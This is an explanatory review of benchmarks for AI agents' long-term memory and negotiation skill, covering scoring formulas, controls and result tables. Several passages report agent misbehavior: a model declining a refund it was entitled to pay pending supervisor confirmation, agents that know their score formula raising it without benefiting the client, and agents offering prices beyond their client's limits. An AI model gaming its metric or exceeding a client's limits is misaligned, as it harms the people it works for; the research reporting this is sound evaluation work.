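Full replay handled changed facts perfectly but cost the most. Its added success per dollar was 2.7 to 3.9 times worse than that of the best alternative in each area. This matters little here, because full replay costs less than a tenth of a cent more per session than the fact store, and one wrong refund would cancel the savings from thousands of sessions. Mishra and Mishra also conclude that reliability matters more than cost at these prices. But their stories last only a few sessions, and replaying months of correspondence would cost far more.

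### Learning from past runs

An assistant should also learn things that no user tells it. If it has ordered from the same supplier's website a hundred times, it should know where the invoices are and which button loses the order. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems can extract this kind of knowledge from records of past work. The records come from 1,540 runs by web agents, about half of them successful, on customized versions of a shop, a forum and the workplace system ServiceNow.

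The team wrote 451 questions about these sites by hand. Some cover what a page contains, such as which button appears on the incident-report form but not on the change-request form. Others cover how a page changes after an action, or what steps a common task takes. In some questions, an inexperienced colleague sends a screenshot and needs help with a recurring trap, and others rest on a false assumption about the site. The team kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the records.

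Each memory system reads either 100 past runs, about 25 million tokens, or roughly 500 runs, about 115 million. It then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence for each question, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, always writes the answer. With 100 runs, the results were:

| Memory system | Correct answers | Time to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | none |
| Plain search | 42.8% | 0.1 seconds |
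| Search plus notes on each run | 51.0% | 0.2 seconds |
| Codex, a coding agent, searching the runs as files | 69.9% | 177 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with an index and instructions | 74.9% | 108 seconds |

The score of AgentRunbook-C, the team's own system, fell only to 70.1% with 500 runs. Its main drawback is the wait of nearly two minutes, so an assistant could not use it often in the middle of a task.

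Wu and colleagues attributed an error to the search if the evidence came from a run that did not contain the answer, and to the answering model misreading the evidence if the run did contain it. The coding agents reduced both kinds of error. When Codex received only the runs that contained the answers, and so did not have to search, it got 98.6% of the questions about page contents right but only 51.7% of those about traps, so better memory alone will not make the trap questions easy. Telling the memory system to point out contradictions helped with questions that contained a false assumption, because raw evidence tended to lead the answering model to accept the assumption.

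LongMemEval-V2 still ends with the system answering a question, and its designers acknowledge that it does not measure whether an agent completes a task. It also scores a system's evidence as a whole. A follow-up, *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), divides the runs into 1,889 page visits and pairs a sample of 60 visits with later questions to measure how useful each memory is.

### Does experience improve later work?

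The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task is a series of five assignments in one job. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. It then measures a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice of known faults for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and the agent must pass each before it sees the next. To pass an assignment, it must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The agent can keep notes and skills from one task to the next, but the underlying model doesn't change.

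Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best of 17 combinations of model and harness, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. When it got feedback after a failure and could resubmit, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination in that setting got past the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and past the fifth in 8.3%.

These scores show that the work is hard, but not whether experience helped. The fall from 62.5% to 8.3% comes partly from the scoring, because an assignment that the agent never reaches counts as failed. Later assignments also have longer checklists, averaging 37 items at the fifth level and 19 at the first. Among agents that reached the next assignment, pass rates rose from a median of 55% at the second assignment to 80% at the fifth. This might be learning, but the tasks in which agents got that far may have been easier for them. Files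 and records from earlier assignments also stay available, so an agent can reread its old report without having remembered anything.

The paper describes a control that has not yet been run, which is to reset the harness to its initial knowledge before each task and compare the scores. The most suggestive result so far is a comparison of two harnesses on the same six models. With feedback, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2% and OpenClaw averaged 16.8%. This is weak evidence because the harnesses differ in much more than memory.

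Strict grading adds some noise, because a single disagreement between the automatic grader and people could decide whether an assignment passes. They agreed on 96.9% of checklist items, which leaves about 23 disagreements in a sample of 60 submissions.

### Why long records are hard

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep track of a long record of actions and results. The records come from a game in which a player tries to guess a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the player learns which attributes match and whether each number should be higher or lower. A search tool lists candidates. A program plays the games and produces logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The tested model then answers questions about the log, such as how often a piece of feedback appeared or which Pokémon fits all the clues.

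The team also made a version that replaced names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". GPT-4.1 identified the hidden Pokémon correctly about 30–40% of the time on shorter logs with the real names. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Some of the apparent memory was therefore knowledge of Pokémon from training.

Scores generally fell as logs grew. At one million tokens GPT-4.1 was below 30%, although Grok-4.1 stayed above 50% even at two million. Fang and colleagues attribute many failures to the amount of text a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one question, which they call the adequate context length. They compared four kinds of question on logs of the same total length, 128,000 tokens:

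| Evidence for the question | Text to go through | GPT-4.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Game feedback, few long turns | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Game feedback, many short turns | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Search results, many short turns | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Search results, few long turns | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

The pattern fits their explanation, but four averages can't prove it, especially since the questions also differ in other ways. *LOCA-bench* (2026) isolates length more directly by keeping the task the same and adding material to the environment, such as extra courses in a university system.

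Qwen3-30B generally scored lower on the Pokémon questions with Mem0, A-Mem or MemoryOS than when it read the log directly. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries and searches lose clues, and the puzzle needs every clue. This makes the game an unusually hard case for memory systems, whereas the office assistant needs one decision from November and could lose most of the other messages without harm.

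### Finding where the memory failed

If the assistant signs the two-year contract, its memory of the November decision may have failed at any of three points. An evaluator can tell them apart as follows:

| Failure | What the evaluator sees | A test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The fact is missing from the memory after the session | Give the memory system cleaner input and see if the fact appears |
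| Stored but not retrieved | The fact is in memory but not in the text the agent received | Keep the memory fixed and search it more thoroughly |
| Retrieved but not used | The agent received the fact, but its action ignores it | Put the fact directly in the prompt and see if the action changes |

*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to architecture and construction. The agent answers questions about a building from a detailed digital model, but some of the facts it needs came up only in earlier chats. For example, to calculate the carbon emissions from a building's materials, it needs quantities from the model and an emission factor that the user once mentioned. The benchmark has 143 such tasks and 4,016 earlier sessions, or about 28 per task.

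An LLM judge checks whether the retrieved text is about the right subject and contains the key facts, and whether the answer uses it. A separate judge decides whether the answer is right and complete. In a sample of 40 tasks, a human expert agreed with the first judge on all 40 and with the second on 38.

Without memory, the agent got no task fully right. With Mem0, the best memory system, it got 32.4% fully right. Mem0 retrieved text on the right subject in 90.1% of tasks, but that text contained the key facts in only 49.3%. The agent rarely failed to use the key facts when it had them, since 47.2% of tasks passed all three memory checks. But at least 14.8% of tasks passed all three and still ended in a wrong or incomplete answer.

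The 49.3% does not show whether Mem0 failed to store the missing facts or failed to find them. A simpler system in the same study helps separate these failures. It keeps notes in one file, and the harness puts the whole file into the prompt, so no search can fail. The key facts were present in only 24.6% of tasks, so in the other three quarters the system had lost them while writing its notes.

Du and colleagues ran two further tests on Mem0. In the first, they kept its stored memories fixed and replaced the agent's model, Grok 4.3, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini made 8.1 searches per task instead of 1.7 and found more of the key facts, so Grok had missed facts that were in the memory. In the second, Mem0 built its memories from only the user's messages, which contained all the planted facts. In the main test it had also read the assistant's replies. Correct answers rose from 32.4% in the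 main test to 52.4%. Mem0 therefore had problems with both storage and retrieval.

Du and colleagues also tested the agent with the earlier messages placed directly in the prompt. It got 83.2% of tasks right when the prompt contained only the user's messages, and 44.1% when it also contained the replies. Du and colleagues measure the loss caused by memory systems from the 83.2% score. Mem0, which scored 32.4%, was given both messages and replies, so the fair baseline for it is 44.1%, which makes the loss about 12 points. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from irrelevant text, which also lowers the score of an agent that has the complete record.

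### When stored preferences conflict

In MERIT, the latest value is always the right one, but this isn't always true of real preferences. Suppose the manager said in November that the office signs no contract longer than twelve months, but a head office document allows two-year contracts for utilities. If nothing shows which rule takes priority, the assistant should not choose one without saying so.

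*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark built from 541 cases like this. In 193 of them, a preference depends on a circumstance that the request leaves out, such as whether the user is on duty. In 121, a habit keeps changing back and forth, so the latest entry may not last. In the other 227, sources conflict. For example, one user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim when someone has verbally promised an exception to the written policy.

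Since several replies can be reasonable, TANGLE scores how the agent handles the conflict. The judge checks whether the agent notices the conflict, explains it, shows suitable confidence, asks for the missing information and invents nothing. A good reply might ask a question, give different advice for each circumstance or suggest a step the user can easily undo.

Each case has two versions. The agent receives a complete set of memories in one, while in the other a memory system has to extract them from dozens of conversations. With complete memories, the five tested models were better at recognizing conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. With extracted memories, the conflict often disappeared because the systems kept the subject but lost the circumstances, dates or sources. Yang and colleagues also found that fixed rules for settling conflicts were not enough.

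These results complicate MERIT's case for overwriting. An agent that stores only the latest value will pay the right refund, but it can't tell from memory that a user's habits alternate or that two people gave different instructions. Keeping old values with their dates and sources would let it do both, if it can work out which value applies. Tests should include conflicts that the agent can settle from memory and conflicts that it can't. TANGLE has only the second kind, so it can't reveal an assistant that asks its user about everything.

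### Memory or general competence?

The main objection to testing memory through actions is that an agent can fail for many other reasons. It might remember the $55 but not know how to use the refund tool. A more capable model might also make better use of a poor memory. A single success rate cannot separate these effects, as the Continual Learning Exam shows, but a few extra runs can.

Tasks that need no memory show whether the agent can do the job at all. In MERIT's pilot, agents without memory passed 83–100% of these tasks but none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are much stronger models, but they also scored zero on hard support tasks when tested later without memory.

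The full-history control can also show when a low score has a cause other than forgetting. With it, the three models in MERIT's main experiment scored 100% on hard support tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75%. The transcripts show that it quoted the amounts correctly but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. This caution is sensible in a job that attracts fraud, but a simple ranking would count it as forgetting. Mishra and Mishra therefore advise comparing each model's score with its own full-history score. The evidence comes from one small batch of tasks, but the control takes little extra work and would catch the same problem elsewhere.

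These controls can show how much a memory system helps a particular agent, but they can't give the system a score that is independent of the agent. In IFCMemoryBench, Mem0 was the best system when Grok did the searching, and a note file with references to the original messages was best when Gemini did. Anyone choosing a memory system should test it with the model they plan to use, and again when they change models.

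## Setting up a negotiation and scoring its result

The evaluator must decide before the negotiation what each side could gain and what it would have if the talks failed, because a negotiated price, unlike a remembered fact, can't be checked against a correct answer.

### What a deal is worth

Suppose the office can get equivalent internet service elsewhere for $100 a month. This is its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what a party gets if it walks away. A party's BATNA determines its reservation price, the price at which signing and walking away are equally good. The office's is $100. The provider's is $60, because below that it would rather not have the customer. The prices between $60 and $100 form the zone of possible agreement.

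A party's surplus is how much better the deal is for that party than its alternative. At $85, the office gains 100 − 85 = $15 and the provider gains 85 − 60 = $25, so the office gets 37.5% of the $40 total. The total is the same at any price in the zone, so the price only determines how the parties split it.

An even split would be $80. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining models, uses this midpoint as its reference. It is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains (20 × 20 = 400 at $80, compared with 15 × 25 = 375 at $85). The midpoint is a standard of fairness, but an assistant working for the office should try to pay less.

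If the provider's floor were $110, there would be no zone of possible agreement. At $105, each side would be $5 worse off than without a deal, so an agent that signs instead of walking away has failed. Zhang and colleagues score such cases separately, so that the points an agent gains by signing readily when a deal is possible don't hide its failures when one isn't. Terms other than price can also rule out a deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a property sale in which the seller insists on residential use and the buyer wants to redevelop.

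### Creating value and claiming it

With more than one issue, the parties can also change the total. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter are settling a salary and a start date. Getting everything she wants on salary is worth 80 points to the candidate, and her preferred start date is worth 20. The recruiter values the same issues at 30 and 70. If neither has a useful alternative, these are some possible agreements:

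| Agreement | Candidate | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Candidate gets her salary, recruiter gets his date | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Candidate gets her date, recruiter gets his salary | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Candidate gets both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Meeting halfway on both issues wastes 50 points. Both sides do better if each concedes the issue it cares less about, which is called creating value. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total, whatever its size. A candidate who gets both issues claims all the value, but the total is no higher than if the two sides had met halfway.

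A test should therefore report both the total and the agent's own share. Ranking by the candidate's score alone would put the last agreement first, and reporting only the total would ignore how well she defended her interests. The scenario must also give the parties different priorities. If both valued salary at 80 points and the date at 20, every agreement would total 100, and they could not raise the total by trading one issue for the other, just as they can't when price is the only issue.

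### Two early designs

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegotiationArena, a platform where two language models play three kinds of game. In the first, a seller whose production cost is 40 offers an object to a buyer who values it at 60, and they have up to ten turns to agree on a price. In the second, the players divide $100, and in the third, they exchange two kinds of resource.

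*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses a setting closer to a public dispute, adapted from a classroom exercise in which a company wants to build a sports complex. Six parties, including an environmental group and a labour union, negotiate five issues. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret number of points for every option, and its score for a deal is the sum of those points, up to 100. Each party also has a minimum score it will accept.

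The company opens, the agents speak for 24 rounds, and the company makes a final proposal. The proposal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum scores, including the company and the project's funder, who both have a veto. If it fails, each party normally gets its minimum score as its BATNA. GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games with the best prompt that Abdelnabi and colleagues found, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20%.

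### Rules that affect the result

The parties' limits have to be private, because agents that know both limits can calculate a fair price without bargaining. In the six-party games the scores are secret, but agents can infer many of them from the public description, which mentions that the environmental group fears harm to dolphins and sea lions and that other cities want compensation. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, therefore tried a baseline in which the company's agent talks to nobody and proposes a deal after one round of reasoning. GPT-4o mini succeeded 90% of the time this way, compared with 80% when all six agents negotiated. The samples are small, but if the conversation mattered much, the silent agent should have done clearly worse. This control is easy to add to any negotiation test.

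Software can also leak an agent's secrets. In the original code for these games, if an agent left out a formatting tag, its private plans went to everyone. García and colleagues found this leak in about 46% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. The harness should keep private reasoning and public messages in separate calls or fields, and withhold any reply it cannot split into the two.

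The number of rounds determines who makes the last offer. In the simplest version of NegotiationArena's dividing game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost any amount above zero. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn, so that the second player made the last offer and the first player decided. Accepting any positive amount was still the best response, but GPT-4 refused small shares much more often. If the round limit varies or the agents don't know it, a deal may fail only because one of them was saving a concession for a later round that didn't happen.

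Who moves first also matters. In the resource game, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when the order was reversed. An evaluator who tested only one order would have picked the wrong winner half the time. In price games, the opening offer tends to pull the final price towards it. Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between the two, although the seller's costs also varied between games, and higher costs may have raised both prices.

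*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by changing only the opening of a camera sale. As the buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller first asked for $550, $432 when the seller first asked for $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, paid slightly more when it made the first offer. Each pair of agents should therefore play in both orders. They should also swap roles, since most models in NegotiationArena did better as buyers than as sellers.

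Binding offers need to be separate from talk. If the assistant writes "we could probably live with $80 if you include installation", a program cannot tell whether this is an offer. NegotiationArena has separate fields for the message, the proposed trade and the answer, and a deal exists only when an agent writes "ACCEPT" in the answer field. A marked offer can still be impossible to carry out. In one game, GPT-3.5 held all the money and offered Claude 2.1 $30 in return for $10. Claude accepted, although it had no money. The harness should reject offers that a party cannot fulfill.

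The final terms should go into a form with one value for each issue, and the scoring program needs a rule for forms it cannot read. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), who replicated the six-party games in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, found that when the company's final proposal was unreadable, the original code graded its last readable one instead, which inflated success rates. Counting every unreadable form as a failed negotiation would treat formatting errors as poor bargaining, so it is better to report these runs separately, as Pollo and colleagues do.

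With readable terms and known limits, a formula can score the result. For a buyer, it is the share of the surplus:

(buyer's ceiling − price) / (buyer's ceiling − seller's floor)

Zhang and colleagues call the average of this share surplus efficiency. It should count failed negotiations as zero whenever a deal was possible. Suppose one agent closes one negotiation in ten, at $70, while another closes all ten at $85. If failures are ignored, the first agent averages 75% of the surplus and the second 37.5%, but if failures count as zero, the first agent's average falls to 7.5%. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated business, counts failures as zero for this reason, even though every model it tested closed at least 96% of its negotiations with honest suppliers. It also lets the score go negative when a buyer pays more than its ceiling. Cutting such scores off at zero would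 give a harmful deal the same score as walking away.

Counting wins instead of measuring surplus can mislead. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent in the dividing game. It then got the larger share in 82% of the decisive games, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more of the negotiations failed.

### Comparing models on the six-party games

Pollo and colleagues wanted to know whether the six-party games can show which of two models negotiates better. They ran three models on the original game and on three others with different stories and scores, 20 times each. They also wrote a simple program with no language model. In it, each party in turn takes the current proposal and improves one randomly chosen issue after another for itself until it reaches its minimum score. These are the percentages of successful final deals:

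| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 percentage points in the base game but lost to it by 55 in Game 3. The 25-point lead is only five games out of 20 and could be partly luck, but the 55-point gap is too large to be luck. Even rewording the base game's story without changing any scores lowered Mistral-Small's result from 80% to 60% and raised Qwen's from 85% to 95%.

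The definition of success can also affect how models compare. Pollo and colleagues tried 16 prompts on the base game, each with a different combination of reasoning steps. Qwen beat GPT-4o mini with every prompt, by margins of 20 to 85 points. When success required all six parties to accept, however, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen with every prompt, although both models' success rates were low.

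Pollo and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models on this benchmark are ambiguous. This is true of rankings based on one game and one prompt, but Qwen beat GPT-4o mini consistently, in all four games. A bigger concern is that the simple program beat GPT-4o mini in all four games and Qwen in two without exchanging a word, so a high score is weak evidence of skill in persuasion.

The voting rule helps explain this. The other five agents never vote, because the software accepts a proposal for them whenever it reaches their minimum. They can influence the deal only by persuading the company, which can ignore them. García and colleagues also found that 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the base game are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse. The agents therefore mostly need to find an acceptable deal, and have little chance to improve it for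 everyone. Game 3 leaves more room for improvement, because only 34 of its 89 acceptable deals are Pareto-optimal.

The games also vary little in subject. All the original stories are about construction projects, and so were all ten new ones that Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt produced stories on other subjects, including a military budget and a conference.

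### Scoring by what people prefer

All these formulas assume that the evaluator knows what the client values. Oh and colleagues tried to learn this from people. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. In some settings the buyer can choose among four similar products, such as cameras, so it might get a good price on the wrong one.

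They score the buyer on a weighted sum called MERIT, which has nothing to do with the memory benchmark of the same name:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share uses the buyer's formula above, with the seller's cost as the floor. The price reduction is how far the buyer moved the price from the seller's first ask towards that cost. The product match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted, using a model that turns product names into vectors. A failed deal scores zero.

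Oh and colleagues set the weights to best predict the choices of 180 people recruited online. Each person compared 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the one in each pair that was better for the buyer. MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting these choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People evidently care about more than the money saved. But in half of the pairs, the two negotiations were for different products, which puts profit alone at an obvious disadvantage because it ignores what the buyer wanted. The evidence that MERIT is better when both negotiations are for the same product is therefore weaker.

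MERIT is also flawed in single-product markets, where the product match is always 1 and every closed deal therefore gets 1.10 points automatically. Suppose the internet provider first asks for $120. A deal at $85 scores about 2.0 out of 3. A deal at $100, the office's ceiling, scores 1.4 and walking away scores zero, although by definition the office gains nothing either way. The score also depends on the seller's first ask. If the provider had started at $200, the same $85 deal would score 2.2.

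People's judgments are most useful for deciding what counts as value, such as how much a buyer would pay to get the right camera. An evaluator can write these values into the scenario as points, like the candidate's 80 and 20, and calculate the surplus from them. Anthropic's experiment with its employees suggests that people's judgments are less useful for judging the price, because participants rated deals about equally fair although one model got better prices. Oh and colleagues also report deal rates, average prices and profits, which a reader should check before relying on MERIT, especially if the agents have seen its formula. When Oh and colleagues put the formula in the prompt, GPT-5.1's average in single-product markets rose from 1.85 to 2.03. The buyers began to estimate the seller's costs, which is a bargaining skill, but an agent that knows how its score is calculated can also raise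 it without getting its client a better deal.

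## Testing negotiators against a fixed, simulated counterpart

An evaluator can rule out a weak counterpart as the reason for a good price by using a program as the counterpart and knowing its rules and hidden information. TERMS-Bench does this for sales in which only the price is negotiated. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests 13 models, each against the same program in the same 1,800 negotiations.

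### How the counterpart decides

The agent plays the buyer or the seller, knows its own reservation price and has up to ten rounds. In each round it makes an offer, accepts the counterpart's last price or leaves, and it can add a message. The counterpart has three hidden characteristics: its reservation price, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A program chooses the counterpart's next move using these characteristics, the prices offered so far and some random noise. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the move into words. The program's formulas ignore the agent's messages, so the agent can't get a better price through persuasion.

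Suppose the counterpart is the internet provider with its floor of $60, and prices may range from $40 to $140. The provider never accepts less than $60. For any other offer, the probability that it accepts is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where

g = 6 × margin + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round / 10)) + reaction to recent offers

The margin is how far the offer is above the floor, as a share of the $100 price range. If the provider's urgency is 0.5, an opening offer of $70 gives g = 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.37 = −0.27, or a 43% chance of acceptance. An opening offer of $85 has a 65% chance. By the tenth round, the time penalty is zero and the reaction to recent offers matters more. Under the benchmark's mildest settings, if the office has hardly moved from $70, a conciliatory provider has an 82% chance of accepting, a neutral one 75% and an aggressive one 65%.

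If a provider doesn't accept an offer, it normally makes a new one, lowering its price by part of the gap between its last price and its floor. With a neutral stance and urgency of 0.5, it gives up 26% of the gap, so the price falls from $110 to $97 and then to about $87, ignoring noise. Urgent counterparts concede faster and aggressive ones more slowly. All counterparts concede more slowly when the agent has been conceding. Under the more reactive settings, an aggressive provider stops conceding if the office raises its offer by $10 a round.

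The provider can leave only if the office's latest offer is below the provider's floor, and not before the fifth round. An offer of $50 would give it an 18% chance of leaving in the fifth round and a 43% chance in the ninth.

### Three situations and six kinds of counterpart

The negotiations come in three regimes. In "overlap", a deal is possible, and the agent's task is to get a good price. In "urgency shift", the reservation prices are the same but the counterpart is in more of a hurry, which a good negotiator could exploit. In "no deal", the buyer's ceiling is below the seller's floor.

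In each regime, the agent meets six families of counterpart without knowing which is which. They all use the formulas above with different settings:

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Hints about its stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Nothing |
| Expressive | Strong | Hints about its stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with very noisy prices | Weak, unreliable hints |
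| Adversarial | Strongest, and 80% have an aggressive stance | Constant pressure |

Each combination of regime and family has 100 negotiations. The agent is the buyer in half and the seller in the rest, and it makes the first offer in half of each group. Seeds fix the hidden characteristics and the program's random draws, so every model gets the same cases. The conversations still diverge once the models make different offers. Each model plays each case once.

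Anyone who reruns the benchmark should check what the agent receives. In the paper, the agent sees the counterpart's price and message and has to infer the tone and stance from the wording. The project page by Zhang and colleagues describes an agent that receives the tone and stance directly, which would make the test easier.

### Why the deal rate misleads

The main score is surplus efficiency, which counts failed negotiations as zero when a deal was possible. It is therefore the product of two factors:

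surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share of the surplus when there is a deal

These are the results for five of the models and three fixed-concession baselines. The baselines are simple programs that move a set percentage of the remaining distance towards their own reservation price with each offer.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
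| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Concede 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Concede 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Concede 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

A ranking by deal rate would put Doubao first, tied with a program that gives away 30% of its remaining room at every step. In a thousand negotiations like the office's, each with a surplus of $40, Doubao would close about six more deals than Claude Opus 4.6. But it would gain its client an average of $21 per negotiation, compared with $28 for Claude.

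The 1% baseline program earns 27% of the surplus without any skill, more than GPT-4o-mini gets by bargaining. It hardly changes its offer, and nearly all its deals come from accepting a price that the counterpart has lowered by itself. The other eight models scored between 0.531 and 0.660. The margins of error are about ±0.015, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are practically tied.

The ranking is less stable in difficult cases, such as those with a narrow zone of possible agreement or an aggressive counterpart. In the hardest 20% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to fifth place with 0.45, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.51. Twelve of the 13 models got a larger share per deal as sellers than as buyers. Most models in NegotiationArena had done better as buyers, so a role advantage in one test may not carry over to another.

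### Limits, violations and beliefs

For the no-deal cases, Zhang and colleagues report the false agreement rate, which is the share of these negotiations that end in a deal. Twelve models scored zero, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one such deal in 600. A low rate shows only that the agent rarely goes beyond its own limit, because the counterpart never goes beyond its own. The fixed-concession programs also score zero because they stop at their limits.

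A negotiation counts as a rule violation if the agent names a price outside the permitted range, makes an invalid move, or offers or accepts a price worse than its own reservation price. Qwen3.6-Plus did this in 2.06% of all negotiations, Grok 4.20 in 1.50% and GLM-5.1 in 1.33%. All of these violations occurred in no-deal cases and involved a price worse than the agent's reservation price. Qwen committed them in 37 of the 600 no-deal negotiations. It usually avoided a loss only because the counterpart wanted an even better price, and a slightly more flexible seller would have turned some of these offers into loss-making contracts.

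An agent can also end a negotiation itself when no deal is possible. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only about 6% of these cases and otherwise waited for the counterpart to leave, while GPT-4o-mini did so in all of them. But GPT-4o-mini also failed to close nearly half of the possible deals, so its readiness to leave isn't evidence that it can tell when a deal is impossible.

Finally, agents report what they believe about the counterpart's hidden characteristics. The belief error is the average of three errors:

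belief error = (price error + urgency error + stance error) / 3

The price error is the distance between the estimated and true reservation prices, as a share of the price range. The urgency error is the difference between the estimated and true urgency. For the stance, the agent gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences from the truth (a Brier score). Giving each stance a probability of one third produces an error of 0.333. Of the ten models with a published stance error, seven did worse than that, and the best, Grok 4.20, scored 0.324. Grok also had the lowest overall belief error but only a middling surplus. The leading models' beliefs did not improve over the ten rounds, and some got worse.

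### Do the counterpart's words cost the agent money?

Candid and Taciturn counterparts bargain by the same rules and differ only in what their messages reveal, as do Expressive and Strategic ones. All 13 models got less of the surplus from the two families that give hints, even though informative messages should help the agent or at least do no harm. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was larger than the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly words lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them play badly.

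However, each family has its own random cases, and all the models play the same ones. If the cases with quiet counterparts happened to be easier, every model would appear to lose from the hints. The fixed-concession programs are a good check because they don't read messages. The same calculation, applied to their published results, gives a loss of 0.002 for the 30% program, but 0.039 for the 10% program and 0.033 for the 1% program. Chance differences in difficulty could therefore account for a good part of the apparent loss.

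A separate experiment that turned the messages off gives better evidence. GPT-5 played the same 720 cases with and without messages, and got 0.522 of the surplus with them and 0.558 without. It also did better without messages in three variants that gave it more information about the counterpart. GPT-4o-mini, tested in the same experiment, did slightly better with messages. In a smaller trial, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 improved about as much as GPT-5 without messages. Strong models seem to lose a few percentage points of the surplus by reacting to words that have no influence on the price.

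### The oracle and the sources of the shortfall

Since the evaluator knows the counterpart's rules, a computer can work out the best way to play against it. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the last round and works backwards. A negotiation that runs out of time is worth zero. In each earlier round, the computer compares accepting, leaving and every possible offer. The value of an offer is

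probability of acceptance × gain + probability of a counter-offer × value of the next round

averaged over the types of counterpart the agent might be facing. The oracle distinguishes roughly 300 types, each a combination of reservation price, urgency and stance. It starts with a probability for each and updates these by Bayes' rule after every move. It also sees the tone and posture behind each message directly, without having to interpret the wording. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 76.3% of the best possible result and Doubao 56.6%.

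To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues run it again with better information. In one condition, each round's prompt includes a summary of the oracle's probabilities. In another, the prompt reveals the counterpart's actual type. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

- inference: what the agent gains from receiving the correct probabilities;
- uncertainty: what it gains from learning the true type instead of probabilities;
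- control: the difference that remains between the informed agent and the oracle.

For four models, the parts were as follows, as percentages of each model's total shortfall:

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The negative numbers are possible because each part is a measured change, and extra information can make an agent play worse. When told the type, Claude Opus 4.7 even beat the oracle. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of types and prices that the oracle uses. But the oracle also has to infer the type, so an agent that is told the type has more information than the oracle.

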